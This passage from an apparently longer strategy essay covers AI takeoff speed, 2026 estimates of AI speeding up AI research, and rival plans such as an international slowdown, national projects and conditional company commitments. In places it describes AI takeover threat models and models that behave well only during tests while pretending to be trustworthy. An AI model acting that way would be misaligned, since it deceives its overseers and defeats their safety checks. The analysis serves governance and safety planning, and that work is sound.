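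Computing power limits the front-runner's progress even if nobody copies its work, because researchers who think four times as fast still have to wait for their experiments to run. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a best guess that making researchers four times as fast would make AI progress only 1.75 times as fast. If that relationship also held for larger speed-ups, researchers ten times as fast would make progress about 2.5 times as fast, and a tenfold speed-up in progress would require researchers 300 times as fast. The relationship is a rough guess, and AI might find ways to learn more from fewer experiments.

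### A decisive advantage in a slow takeoff

If the takeoff is slow, several projects will probably go through it at the same time, as Bostrom expected. Kokotajlo (2019) argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that one of them might still become able to overpower the rest. The argument starts from the AI researcher Paul Christiano's prediction that the future will be like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster.

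Kokotajlo observed that during and after the Industrial Revolution, a lead of 30 years was often overwhelming. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, once navies had iron-hulled steamships, and the Germany of 1939 could probably have defeated the entire world of 1910. No country ever got 30 years ahead of all the others. But if everything happened 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of four months to three years might be enough, and leads of that length are common in technology. Kokotajlo put the chance that a single project could gain a decisive advantage at 30 percent or more.

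The leading project could use everyone else's published discoveries while keeping its own secret, so it would not have to invent more than the rest of the world combined. Kokotajlo expected leaks and spying to increase much less than the speed of research, because companies would still consist of people. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb. England failed to keep its industrial technology at home, but it is much harder to stop technology from leaving a whole economy than from leaving one company. Investors could also fund the leading project for years while it sold little.

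In Kokotajlo's illustration, the leading companies "go quiet" early in the takeoff, and spying, sales and leaks shrink the front-runner's lead from a year to six months. At 10 to 100 times the industrial-era pace, six months would equal five to 50 years of progress at the old rate. It would reach the 30-year mark only if progress were at least 60 times as fast. The historical examples also mostly predate nuclear weapons, so, like the Gulf War, they are poor evidence about overcoming nuclear deterrence.

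In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021), where DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage, Kokotajlo later withdrew the central step. The original argument had confused two measures of a lead, the number of secret ideas the leader has and the time a rival needs to catch up. Kokotajlo compares two projects to identical cars that enter a motorway three seconds apart. The gap between them grows from 30 metres at 10 metres a second to 90 metres at 30 metres a second, but the second car is still three seconds behind. Similarly, a lead of 30 months of ordinary progress takes only three months to close once the rival, like the leader, is ten times as fast.

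The leader does even worse if most new ideas are public. Kokotajlo represents these ideas as a strong wind that pushes both cars equally and provides 90 percent of the first car's acceleration. The distance between the cars then grows only slightly, while the time between them shrinks a lot. If research everywhere became ten times as fast and the leader's stock of secrets stayed the same, a three-month lead would fall to nine days. Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead throughout a slow takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the 20th century.

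Which measure matters in a conflict is unclear. When a reader asked whether the ability to overpower others might depend on the lead in ideas, Kokotajlo answered "Maybe." If the front-runner can act within three months, its rival has to fight with what it already has, even if it could have matched the front-runner later. But if the front-runner needs a year to turn its discoveries into weapons, the rival has time to do the same.

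Even after the correction, Kokotajlo thought a slow takeoff could end in a decisive advantage if research was concentrated enough. A company that did 30 percent of the strategically important research at the start would probably have enough. It might not need to win a war, because it could use its AI to gain control of a government through lobbying and political campaigns. With three American companies at the frontier in 2026, a 30 percent share is imaginable, although Chinese developers and chip makers also contribute a good deal.

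### How much weight a fast takeoff deserves

A planner who thinks a fast takeoff is unlikely might still have good reason to prepare for it, because the value of preparing for a scenario is the scenario's probability multiplied by the difference preparation would make if it happened. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* calls this difference "leverage". The note is about how soon powerful AI will arrive rather than how long the takeoff will last, but the method works for both.

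Suppose a planner gives a fast takeoff a 20 percent chance and a slow one 80 percent. The planner can fund one of two programmes that cost the same. The first would raise the chance of a good outcome by five percentage points in a fast takeoff, and the second would raise it by one point in a slow takeoff. The first would therefore raise the chance by an average of one point (0.2 × 5) and the second by 0.8 points (0.8 × 1). The planner should choose the first, even though a fast takeoff is only a quarter as likely as a slow one.

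In 2014, Cotton-Barratt and Ord gave a reason to expect such a difference. In a slow takeoff, researchers would see what sort of AI they had to make safe, so their work might be several times more useful than work done in advance. Public concern would also spread, and society might then do hundreds of times as much safety work as before. In a fast takeoff there would be little time for either, so the world would depend mainly on earlier preparation. Cotton-Barratt and Ord therefore recommended that safety researchers concentrate on fast takeoffs.

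Safety work done now could be worth much more if the takeoff is fast. Suppose researchers have done ten units of safety work before the takeoff, and a slow takeoff would add another 1,000. One extra unit now would increase the total by 10 percent in a fast takeoff but only about 0.1 percent in a slow one. If the benefit depended on the percentage increase, that unit would be worth about 100 times as much in a fast takeoff. Preparing for a fast takeoff would then be worthwhile even if the chance of one were only a few percent.

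Early work on policy may also be wasted in a slow takeoff. According to the forum discussion *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes*, capable AI would cause large economic and probably social changes before it became superhuman. An organisation or law designed for today's world might not survive those changes, or might no longer matter.

However, if there is little time, people may not be able to do much. Forethought accepts that worlds in which powerful AI arrives soon are more neglected and have a higher risk of AI takeover. But if it arrives later, people who want to reduce the risk will have more money and staff and a better understanding of the problem. Forethought also thinks that avoiding a takeover is worth more if AI arrives later, because humanity is then more likely to use the future well. In the example above, if a good outcome after a slow takeoff were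 worth one and a half times as much, the slow case would be worth 1.2 points and the fast case still one, which would reverse the planner's choice.

These estimates therefore depend heavily on numbers that nobody can measure. They still show that it would be a mistake to ignore fast takeoffs because they are unlikely, or to plan only for them because they are the most frightening.

### When preparing makes a fast takeoff more likely

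Cotton-Barratt and Ord limited their advice to technical research. They thought it would be a mistake to assume a fast takeoff when choosing an overall strategy, since the strategy could affect how fast the takeoff was. Because they considered a slow takeoff much safer, they thought people should generally push towards one. They even suggested that it might be better to build AI modelled on the brain because, although it would be harder to understand, it might improve itself more slowly. They also warned that talking about the power of recursive self-improvement could encourage someone to try it.

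Secrecy is the clearest case of a plan changing the odds it was based on. A government that expects one project to win within months has reason to hide its research, but rivals who notice that the project has stopped publishing may assume it is close to winning and speed up their own research.

Suppose that a fast takeoff has a 20 percent chance, and that the chance of a good outcome is 30 percent in a fast takeoff and 70 percent in a slow one. The overall chance of a good outcome is then 62 percent. If secret preparations raised the chance of a good outcome in a fast takeoff to 40 percent and changed nothing else, the overall chance would rise to 64 percent. But if they also raised the chance of a fast takeoff from 20 to 35 percent, the overall chance would fall to 59.5 percent. The preparations would do more harm than good if they raised the chance of a fast takeoff above about 27 percent.

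Some preparations would help in a fast takeoff without making one much more likely, such as better security for model weights, research on making AI safe, and a draft agreement that governments could adopt at short notice. The objection that preparing for a fast takeoff makes one more likely applies mainly to plans that require secrecy or speed for their own sake. It is also weaker if AI will speed up research everywhere so much that the takeoff will be fast whatever anyone does. Researchers can now study more easily how close that is to happening, because the leading companies publish some figures on their own research.

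### Research speed in 2026

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026) reported how often the company's AI agents finished research tasks without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated success rate rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 percent. The agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. OpenAI still described people as central to AI development, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

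These shares give a rough value for k. If agents did 46 percent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the work would take 54 percent as long, a speed-up of about 1.9. March's 23 percent would give a speed-up of 1.3. The real figure could be lower, because people have to check the results and wait for experiments, or higher, because agents also help with tasks they can't finish alone.

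In October, Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gave a more cautious account of Google DeepMind's own work. It found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI was automating some parts of the process. A few weeks later the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both statements can be true if AI helps with many steps but people still set the overall pace. Kavukcuoglu gave a broad description rather than a measurement, so the October finding is better evidence about k.

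The highest estimate comes from outside assessors at METR, who worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did on average from March 2024 to October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the extra speed. That would put k at about 1.8. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change.

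The estimate relies heavily on Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's capability index. When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up fell to 1.4. One possible reason is that Anthropic's earlier models were better than their scores suggested. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to the tests than other companies do. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, guesses that Anthropic's index contains more programming and agent tasks, while progress in mathematics has more influence on Epoch AI's. If so, Anthropic's index may be a better measure than Epoch AI's of AI's ability to do AI research, but a worse measure of its general ability.

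METR's figure is also hard to reconcile with what others have said about individual researchers. Redwood Research's rough guess was that AI would have to make researchers more than four times as fast to produce a k of 1.8, and that the real figure at Anthropic was about 1.55. Anthropic reported that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–24. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that this made them more than twice as productive, but some colleagues at METR disagreed. Anthropic's models may have improved a great deal since these estimates, computing power may matter less than Redwood Research thought, or METR's figure may be too high. Outsiders cannot easily tell, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers.

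### Two readings of the evidence

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads METR's assessment as a sign that a fast takeoff may be near. METR found no clear bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, and Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early warning threshold by July.

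Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data from OpenAI and Google to reach nearly the opposite conclusion. Forecasts of a fast takeoff often extrapolate from how long a task AI can complete in tests. By one such estimate, the best models of September could complete tasks almost 27 hours long with an 80 percent success rate. Naam calculates that this is 133 times the length OpenAI's internal data suggest for real research, which is about 12 minutes. Tests favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark, while much real work is messier.

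Naam's comparison is a good reason not to read k directly from test scores, but it is weaker evidence about the future. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were rising quickly and becoming harder to measure. In the calculation for OpenAI's agents, research can go twice as fast if agents do half the work, four times as fast if they do three quarters, 10 times as fast at 90 percent, and 20 times as fast at 95 percent. Because most of the speed-up comes from automating the last part of the work, a k below 2 today does not show that a k of 10 is far away.

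### What this implies for today's leads

The evidence for 2026 suggests that k is between slightly more than 1 and 3, and about 2 at Anthropic. A k of 2 would be large by historical standards, but it would not by itself make today's leads decisive. If k were 2 and superintelligence were five years of ordinary progress away, a rival eight months behind would have covered almost three quarters of the distance when the leader reached it.

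Neither of the two leading companies has much of a lead for faster progress to multiply. On Epoch AI's index, Anthropic and OpenAI were level in October and almost tied in November. If Anthropic had doubled its pace for a year while OpenAI kept its old pace, Anthropic would have gained a year of ordinary progress on OpenAI, or about 14 points. The near tie suggests either that OpenAI has sped up by a similar amount or that METR's estimate for Anthropic is too high.

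The gap with China has not widened as the simple calculation predicts either. It shrank from about nine index points in November 2025 to five, the gap between Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3. If American developers had doubled their pace and Chinese ones had not, the gap would have grown by about seven points every six months. Chinese developers have evidently sped up too, whether by using AI in their own research or by copying American models.

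That could change if the United States succeeded in stopping Chinese developers from copying American models and using overseas computing power. If Chinese developers then returned to their old pace, a lead of four to eight months would become eight to 16 months of ordinary progress with a k of 2, or 12 to 24 months with a k of 3. These policies would not widen the gaps between American companies, so they would benefit the government much more than any single company.

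Unreleased models could still make these comparisons wrong. If a company kept its best model for its own research and went quiet in the way Kokotajlo described, its lead could grow for months before competitors or any government noticed.

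## Planning for one outcome or for several

The evidence on research speed leaves both a fast and a slow takeoff possible, and nobody knows whether rival governments will cooperate. An actor therefore has to choose a plan before it knows the answer to either question. It can concentrate on the outcome it wants most or prepare for several.

Promoting an outcome means trying to make it more likely, while planning for it means preparing so that things go well if it happens. For example, a government promotes a treaty by pressing Beijing to sign it, and plans for one by training inspectors. The two often go together, but an actor can promote one outcome while planning for others.

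### The case for a single target

Two MIRI researchers, Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, described four ways the world might respond to advanced AI and found only one acceptable:

- **Off Switch and Halt:** Countries build the technical and legal means to stop dangerous AI development on demand, and at some point they use them.
- **US National Project:** The US government races to build advanced AI and gain control over AI development worldwide.
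- **Light-Touch:** Private companies continue to develop AI with little government involvement, much as they do today.
- **Threat of Sabotage:** Countries keep AI progress slow by threatening to sabotage one another's projects, as under MAIM.

Barnett and Scher rated each scenario for four dangers. One is lock-in, in which the world gets stuck with harmful values or rulers, such as a permanent global dictatorship.

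| | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Off Switch and Halt** | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| **US National Project** | High | Low | High | High |
| **Light-Touch** | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| **Threat of Sabotage** | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These ratings are judgements of each scenario as if it had already come about, and they don't include the odds that it will. Barnett and Scher admit that a halt would be difficult to achieve and that it isn't a complete strategy, since the world would still have to decide what to do afterwards. The table is therefore a reason to promote a halt, but it doesn't settle how much effort should go into the other three scenarios.

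Barnett and Scher separate the ability to halt from the decision to halt, which makes their goal easier for others to support. Somebody who doubts that AI is dangerous enough to stop today might still want governments to be able to stop it in an emergency. Their list of about 400 research questions also covers the scenarios they reject. They ask, for example, how a national project could recognise that it had become too dangerous, and how countries that threaten one another with sabotage could move to an agreement with inspections. They therefore aim for one outcome but study how to reach it from several scenarios. Scher and colleagues published their draft halt agreement six months later.

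The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario that a group of forecasters published in July 2026, has a different target. Its six authors include Kokotajlo and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. They recommend "Plan A", in which a deal between the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Thomas Larsen, the lead author, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that development would then take perhaps a decade instead of a single year. Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, summarises the main steps:

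1. In 2029 the United States proposes the deal and China accepts. Chip makers and owners of large data centres declare their purchases and sales, and all new training stops. By the end of the year, each side is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1 percent of AI computing power.
2. In 2030 AI research resumes, but more slowly. Developers publish almost all of it, so companies in many countries can catch up with the frontier.
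3. In 2035 AI matches the best human experts in every field, and developers stop making it more capable. They use these AIs, under close guard, to work on alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals people intend.
4. In 2040 regulators trust the AIs enough to let development continue towards superintelligence.

In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander (2026), who helped write the plan, gives two reasons to publish it in such detail even if nobody adopts it soon. One comes from the economist Milton Friedman, who thought that real political change happens in a crisis and favours whoever has a plausible plan ready. The other is that voters can use Plan A to judge other proposals. If a politician wants to ban data centres or relax safety rules to compete with China, voters can ask where that policy would eventually lead and whether it would be better than Plan A.

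Writing out the details also tests a policy. The authors argue that most AI policies look much less promising when someone tries to tell a plausible story in which they succeed. In their own story, for example, they had to explain why China would accept an enforced tie. Their answer is that China would be losing the race and worried about the same dangers.

A shared target can also help bring about an outcome. In one version of Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma, a government did better by holding back only if it was more than 50 percent confident that the other would do the same. If a well-known plan raised each side's confidence from 40 to 60 percent, holding back would become the better choice for both, even with the same payoffs and technology. But this works only if officials in both governments take the plan seriously, which a scenario published by a nonprofit can't ensure.

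### Recommending an unlikely plan

Plan A describes a strategy that its authors don't expect to happen. They compared it with four other plans that the United States might follow from 2029, and Hamamoto reports their estimates. The third column gives the range of odds across five of the authors. The last column gives co-author Eli Lifland's estimates of the chance that people would keep control of AI if the United States tried each plan.

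| Plan | What happens | Odds of happening | Chance of avoiding AI takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | The United States and China agree on a verified slowdown. | 3–15% | 72% |
| **B** | The United States sabotages Chinese AI and uses its longer lead for safety work. | 8–15% | 50% |
| **C+** | The United States slows its own companies by law. | 8–25% | 45% |
| **C** | The leading company uses part of its lead for safety work. | 10–20% | 40% |
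| **D** | Companies race at almost full speed. | 25–50% | 25% |

The authors also describe a "Plan S", an indefinite halt. They think it might be better than Plan A but expect such an agreement to collapse within a decade or so. Safety researchers would have learned less by then without more capable AI to study. Alexander adds that a government might hide 1.5 percent of its chips, and that the authors think it would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage with them. Plan A is meant to finish before the agreement collapses or a government gains that advantage.

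Plan A may be worth the work even at odds of 3 to 15 percent. If a campaign moved ten percentage points of probability from Plan D to Plan A, the chance of avoiding a takeover would rise by 4.7 points by Lifland's estimates (10 percent of the difference between 72 percent under Plan A and 25 percent under Plan D). The five authors' odds for Plan D average about 33 percent, so to gain as much by preparing for Plan D, safety researchers would have to raise the chance of avoiding a takeover in that world from 25 to about 39 percent. Nobody knows which would be easier. Lifland says he is very much not confident in the exact estimates, though he is confident that Plan A is much better than Plans B to D.

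A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement made a more general argument for focus, using an idea from card games. A losing player assumes that the next card will be the one they need, because nothing they do will matter if it isn't. The commenter argued that people who think humanity will almost certainly lose control of AI in most futures should likewise prepare for the few in which it could keep control. The commenter didn't think Plan A was good enough for those futures, because it would let researchers keep publishing better algorithms.

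### The case for several plans

Greenblatt had given rather different advice nine months before Plan A appeared. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, ordered plans by how much political will they need, which largely determines how much time there is for safety work:

- **Plan A:** Strong international cooperation allows about ten years of safety work and a slow takeoff.
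- **Plan B:** The US government secures a lead of one to three years and uses it for safety work.
- **Plan C:** The leading company has two to nine months, and tries to reach a point where it can hand the work over to AIs it trusts.
- **Plan D:** The company has little interest in safety, so a small team inside it does what it can with a limited share of the computing power.
- **Plan E:** Almost nobody is working on the problem, so the priority is to create more political will.

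Greenblatt estimated that the risk of an AI takeover ranged from 7 percent under Plan A to 75 percent under Plan E, but advised putting most effort into Plans C and D, which depend mainly on the leaders and staff of AI companies. The plan letters roughly match those in *AI 2040*, although Plan B there includes sabotage.

The later support for Plan A doesn't contradict this, because someone can promote an international deal and still spend most of their time preparing for a world without one. Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* quotes Greenblatt as saying that Plan A isn't likely to happen but that "pushing for something like this seems worthwhile".

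How much effort the fallbacks deserve depends on how well they would work, and *AI 2040* gives widely differing estimates from its six authors. Larsen and Kokotajlo put the risk of a takeover under their version of Plan C at about 70 percent, Lifland and Romeo Dean at about 50, Brendan Halstead at about a third and Greenblatt at about 20. Someone who agrees with Larsen and Kokotajlo will mostly want to avoid Plan C, while someone who agrees with Greenblatt has good reason to prepare for it. People can therefore agree about politics and still plan differently because they disagree about the technical problem.

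### Alignment and time

The best strategy also depends on how hard alignment is and how soon AGI arrives. If alignment is fairly easy and AGI is decades away, governments can regulate companies step by step and add international rules as they go. If alignment is fairly easy but AGI is less than five years away, there may be no time for this. A national project looks better in that case, because a trustworthy leader might be able to stop terrorists or hostile states from misusing AI. If alignment is very hard and time is short, a worldwide halt looks best, because whoever won the race could not control the result. A halt may also be best when AGI is only a year or two away, even if alignment is easy, because society would have almost no time to prepare.

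Nobody knows how hard alignment is, so a planner who commits to one of these strategies is betting on how hard it will turn out to be. It is safer to start with a strategy that is easy to leave. Governments that already regulate AI together can tighten their rules into a halt, or one of them can start a national project if cooperation fails. Moving from a national project to cooperation is harder, because rivals who have spent years racing have little reason to trust each other. Governments could relax a halt into regulated development, but AI might then advance very suddenly if chips had kept improving during the halt.

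Kokotajlo has since moved towards a plan that keeps more options open. *AI 2040* starts with an international deal, but less than three weeks after its publication, Kokotajlo said in an interview that the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). In August the AI Futures Project suggested several ways to do this, such as making companies reserve 70 percent of their computing power for customers. If China refused to join, the United States would be following something like Plan C+, and if China accepted, the two countries would have begun Plan A.

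### How many things must go right

Google's safety plan of April 2025 depends on at least eight conditions. If eight conditions were independent and each had a 90 percent chance of being true, a plan that needed all of them would have a 43 percent chance of working (0.9⁸). The chance would be higher if the conditions tended to be true together.

One remedy is to add plans that don't need the same conditions, which some people call planning breadth-first. Suppose a planner has three such plans, each with eight conditions, and only one of them has to work. The chance that at least one succeeds depends on how many conditions the three have in common:

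| Conditions that all three plans share | Chance that at least one plan works |
|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| Two of the eight | 73% |
| Six of the eight | 53% |
| All eight | 43% |

Plans for different political situations often depend on the same technical conditions. A treaty, a national project and a careful company may all need tests that can distinguish a trustworthy AI from one that is pretending to be trustworthy. If no such test exists, all three could fail for the same reason. A planner with limited resources may therefore gain more from a second way to meet a shared condition than from another political strategy. Google's plan does some of this by including methods to stop a model from developing harmful goals and others to limit the damage if it develops them anyway.

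Plan A also depends on many conditions. Mowshowitz collected reactions to it, including one from the AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn, who first thought too many unlikely things had to go right. Hobbhahn then decided that this reflected how hard the problem was and that Plan A was a good plan. Tyler John had the same first reaction and still wanted "more nimble plans". Greenblatt thinks a partial or clumsy version of Plan A would still be useful, because verification and openness about research would achieve a lot by themselves. If Greenblatt is right, multiplying the odds of every step understates Plan A's value.

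### A worked comparison

An example with invented figures shows when it is better to plan for one outcome than for several. Suppose there are three possible worlds: one where governments cooperate closely, one where a single government leads, and one where safety depends on whatever lead a single company has. A specialised plan prepares only for cooperation, while a mixed plan prepares for all three.

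| | Strong cooperation | One government leads | Only a company's lead | Overall chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Odds of this world** | 20% | 30% | 50% | |
| **Specialised plan** | 80% | 10% | 10% | 24% |
| **Mixed plan** | 60% | 40% | 30% | 39% |

The mixed plan's overall chance of success is 0.2 × 60 + 0.3 × 40 + 0.5 × 30, or 39 percent. It is the weaker plan if governments cooperate, but they probably won't. Even if it always failed when they did, its overall chance would still be 27 percent.

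The specialised plan would be better if the fallbacks hardly worked. If the mixed plan succeeded only 12 percent of the time in the second and third worlds, its overall chance would be about 22 percent, slightly below the specialised plan's 24. The commenter's card-game comparison referred to this situation.

Focusing on one outcome can also help by making that outcome more likely. Suppose that people who work only on cooperation campaign so well that the odds of the three worlds become 50, 20 and 30 percent. Their specialised plan then succeeds 45 percent of the time, compared with the mixed plan's original 39 percent. To beat the mixed plan's original figure, they would need to raise the odds of cooperation from 20 to at least 41 percent, assuming that the odds of the other two worlds fall in the same proportions as before.

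However, the mixed planners might also run a campaign. If it were just as successful, the mixed plan would reach 47 percent and again do slightly better than the specialised one. If it had only half the effect, the mixed plan would reach 43 percent and do slightly worse. It would need about three quarters of the effect to match the specialised plan. Anyone arguing for specialising must therefore show both that campaigning for one outcome makes it more likely and that people would campaign much less effectively if they also prepared for other outcomes.

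### What fallbacks cost

Fallbacks take money and people, and an official who spends the day designing a national project can't spend it negotiating. Some preparations reduce this burden because they are useful for several plans. Securing model weights helps both a company that has to rely on its own lead and a group of governments that wants to keep dangerous models away from terrorists. A register of AI chips would help enforce either a slowdown or a complete halt. Even so, Parikh, in *Five plans for navigating the intelligence explosion*, doubts that many policies fit every plan. A plan for American dominance works best if secrets spread slowly, while a plan to make society more resistant to attacks benefits from wide access to good AI.

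Even advocates of a slowdown disagree about whether to publish AI research. Plan A would make nearly all of it public so that outsiders could spot unsafe work and no company could secretly train an AI to serve its chief executive. MIRI's draft agreement would restrict much of the same research. A government couldn't fully prepare for both plans, since it can't make an algorithm secret again after publishing it.

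A visible fallback might also weaken a campaign for a treaty by suggesting that its supporters expect to lose. If safety advocates describe in detail how a careful company could manage alone, politicians may decide that they don't need a treaty. But a fallback can strengthen a negotiator. A government that has already made its own AI industry safer has less to lose if talks fail, so the other side gains less by delaying. Nobody seems to have measured which effect is larger. The answer probably depends largely on the type of fallback, since more safety research would worry a rival much less than a secret military project would.

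A secret military project could also help start the race it was meant to guard against. Suppose that, in the worked example, the mixed planners' campaign had raised the odds of cooperation to 50 percent, but their preparations then frightened a rival and returned the odds to 20, 30 and 50 percent. The mixed plan would fall from 47 to 39 percent, below the specialised plan's 45. According to Hamamoto, *AI 2040* expresses "complicated feelings" about its own Plan B for a similar reason. Done well, Plan B might buy more time than Plan C, but the fear is that a government would carry out the sabotage and leave out the slowdown.

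Talking about a race may be risky too. The researcher Richard Ngo, who helped improve Plan A before publication, thinks it relies too heavily on the idea of a race with China and expects other disruptions. If both governments fear the effects of AI at home, they may be more cautious than the scenario suggests, and advice that treats each as the other's enemy could make them less cautious. Mowshowitz also dislikes the idea of a race, but replies that officials in Washington already think in terms of one and would dismiss a plan that ignored it.

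A plan with no fallback is also dangerous. If a slowdown collapsed after several years, the world would have many more chips than before. In the interview that Rodriguez and Cox wrote up, Kokotajlo said the new race might start with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power as there would have been without the deal. Plan A therefore includes preparations for its own failure. China would build its new data centres in Canada and the United States would build its own in Mongolia, where the other country could easily threaten them. If the deal collapsed, the United States and Canada would try to seize the Chinese data centres, and China would destroy them first. The reverse would happen in Mongolia.

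If this worked, both countries would be roughly back where they were before the deal, and neither would gain much by leaving it. A secret national project would instead give its owner more to gain by leaving. The Canadian part of the plan may be politically unrealistic. Mowshowitz quotes a reader who couldn't imagine Canadian voters accepting thousands of Chinese data centres, especially on sites their government had chosen because the United States could easily attack them.

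### Dividing the work

Different organisations can specialise in different plans, so that each can concentrate on one while the field prepares for several outcomes. This already happens to some extent. MIRI works on a halt to AI development, and the AI Futures Project works on a deal with China. A post on Anthropic's alignment blog describes a plan for a world with little regulation and strong competition, in which developers can't count on having years to understand their systems before using them. Its author argues that researchers should focus on detecting misaligned AI early, and thinks they can probably manage without a deep understanding of how it works.

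In the worked example, a group that only promoted cooperation could run its campaign without appearing to expect failure, while other groups quietly prepared for the worlds in which the campaign failed. The chance of success would be 47 percent if the groups together were as well prepared as the mixed planners and the campaign had its full effect. But too many specialists may choose the plans they find most attractive and leave likely but unpleasant worlds to others. Parikh doesn't think working out one plan for everybody would be very productive, but would like people to explain which plan their work supports and why its conditions are realistic. That would make it easier to notice gaps and projects that undermine one another.

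The US government can't divide the work in this way. It has to decide whether to sell chips to China, whether to let companies publish their research and whether to admit foreign inspectors, and it can't leave some of these decisions to an agency that prefers another plan. But a president has less reason to treat the odds as fixed. The estimate of 3 to 15 percent for Plan A is mostly a forecast of what the American and Chinese governments will choose. A president who had decided to propose the deal would mainly need to know how likely China was to accept, and those odds could be much higher.

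A company has much less influence over which plan governments choose, so it has more reason to take the odds as given and prepare to use whatever lead it has. It can still campaign for an agreement. But its preparations will look to its rivals much like an attempt to win, and it will have to persuade them that it would give up its lead if governments reached a deal.

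## How a promise to join a shared effort would work

A company that wants rivals to believe it would give up its lead can make a conditional commitment, promising to join a shared effort if acting alone fails. Such a promise has four parts: a trigger that brings it into force, a judge who decides whether the trigger has occurred, a duty the company must then carry out, and a penalty for refusing.

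In a complete promise, a company might commit to stop training and lend half its chips to a joint project if testers chosen by all the leading companies cannot confirm by the end of 2027 that its best model is under control. The company would deposit $20 billion with a bank in advance and lose it if it refused to comply.

### What counts as failure

Acting alone can fail because the company has lost its lead, because it can't show that its AI is safe, or because a rival is about to win.

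A lost lead is the easiest of these triggers to observe, because outsiders soon test any model a company releases. They can't test unreleased models, so a company could still hide how far ahead it was. A promise with this trigger also does little to reassure rivals, since a company that has fallen behind has good reason to want a share of someone else's project anyway.

Outsiders can see that an AI model has a dangerous ability, such as breaking into well-defended networks, so a company can set a threshold for that ability and later admit to crossing it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, reported that the company's Astra model had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity under OpenAI's own rules. Proving that a model is safe is much harder, because it may behave well only during tests. A promise can deal with this by putting the burden of proof on the company,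 taking effect unless an agreed assessor signs a statement by a certain date that the model is safe. Everyone can see whether the assessor has signed, although the assessor still has a difficult judgement to make.

The hardest trigger to judge is whether a rival is about to win, because a company would have to guess what its competitors' private models can do and how much further they have to go. A company confident in its own research will tend to conclude that no rival is about to win. OpenAI nevertheless chose this trigger for the best-known promise of this kind.

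### OpenAI's promise to stop and assist

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI worried that late-stage AGI development would become a race with no time for safety. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

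The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. It doesn't say who would estimate the odds of building it. One careful forecaster could give a rival a 40 percent chance while another, looking at the same evidence, gave it 60 percent, and the promise would apply only if the second was right. It is also unclear what would happen if two companies were close to AGI at the same time. Anthropic and OpenAI were almost level in November 2026, and each could argue that the other should assist.

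OpenAI could also avoid its duty by deciding that a rival was not "value-aligned". *Can AI’s leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?* (Murgia, 2026) describes a deep schism between OpenAI and Anthropic, so OpenAI might not find it hard to decide this about Anthropic. Some such condition is necessary, because nobody would want OpenAI to help a reckless project. But it means the promise doesn't apply when a reckless project is ahead. The promise also doesn't apply when OpenAI itself is ahead and can't control its own AI.

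OpenAI's duty under the Charter is just as vague. To "stop competing", OpenAI might only have to stop training larger models, or it might have to give up ChatGPT. It could "assist" a rival by lending a few safety researchers or by handing over all its chips. The Charter names no judge and sets no penalty for breaking the promise.

### Whether the clause still stands

In 2023, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* still cited the clause as part of a structure meant to give the company good incentives. Another part was a cap on investors' returns, which OpenAI has since removed. OpenAI didn't mention the Charter when it proposed a new corporate structure in December 2024.

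The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, insisted that the company keep its Charter, which describes the principles it will use to carry out its mission. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires OpenAI to publish the Charter, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists a similar condition. A San Francisco court would settle any dispute about the California agreement.

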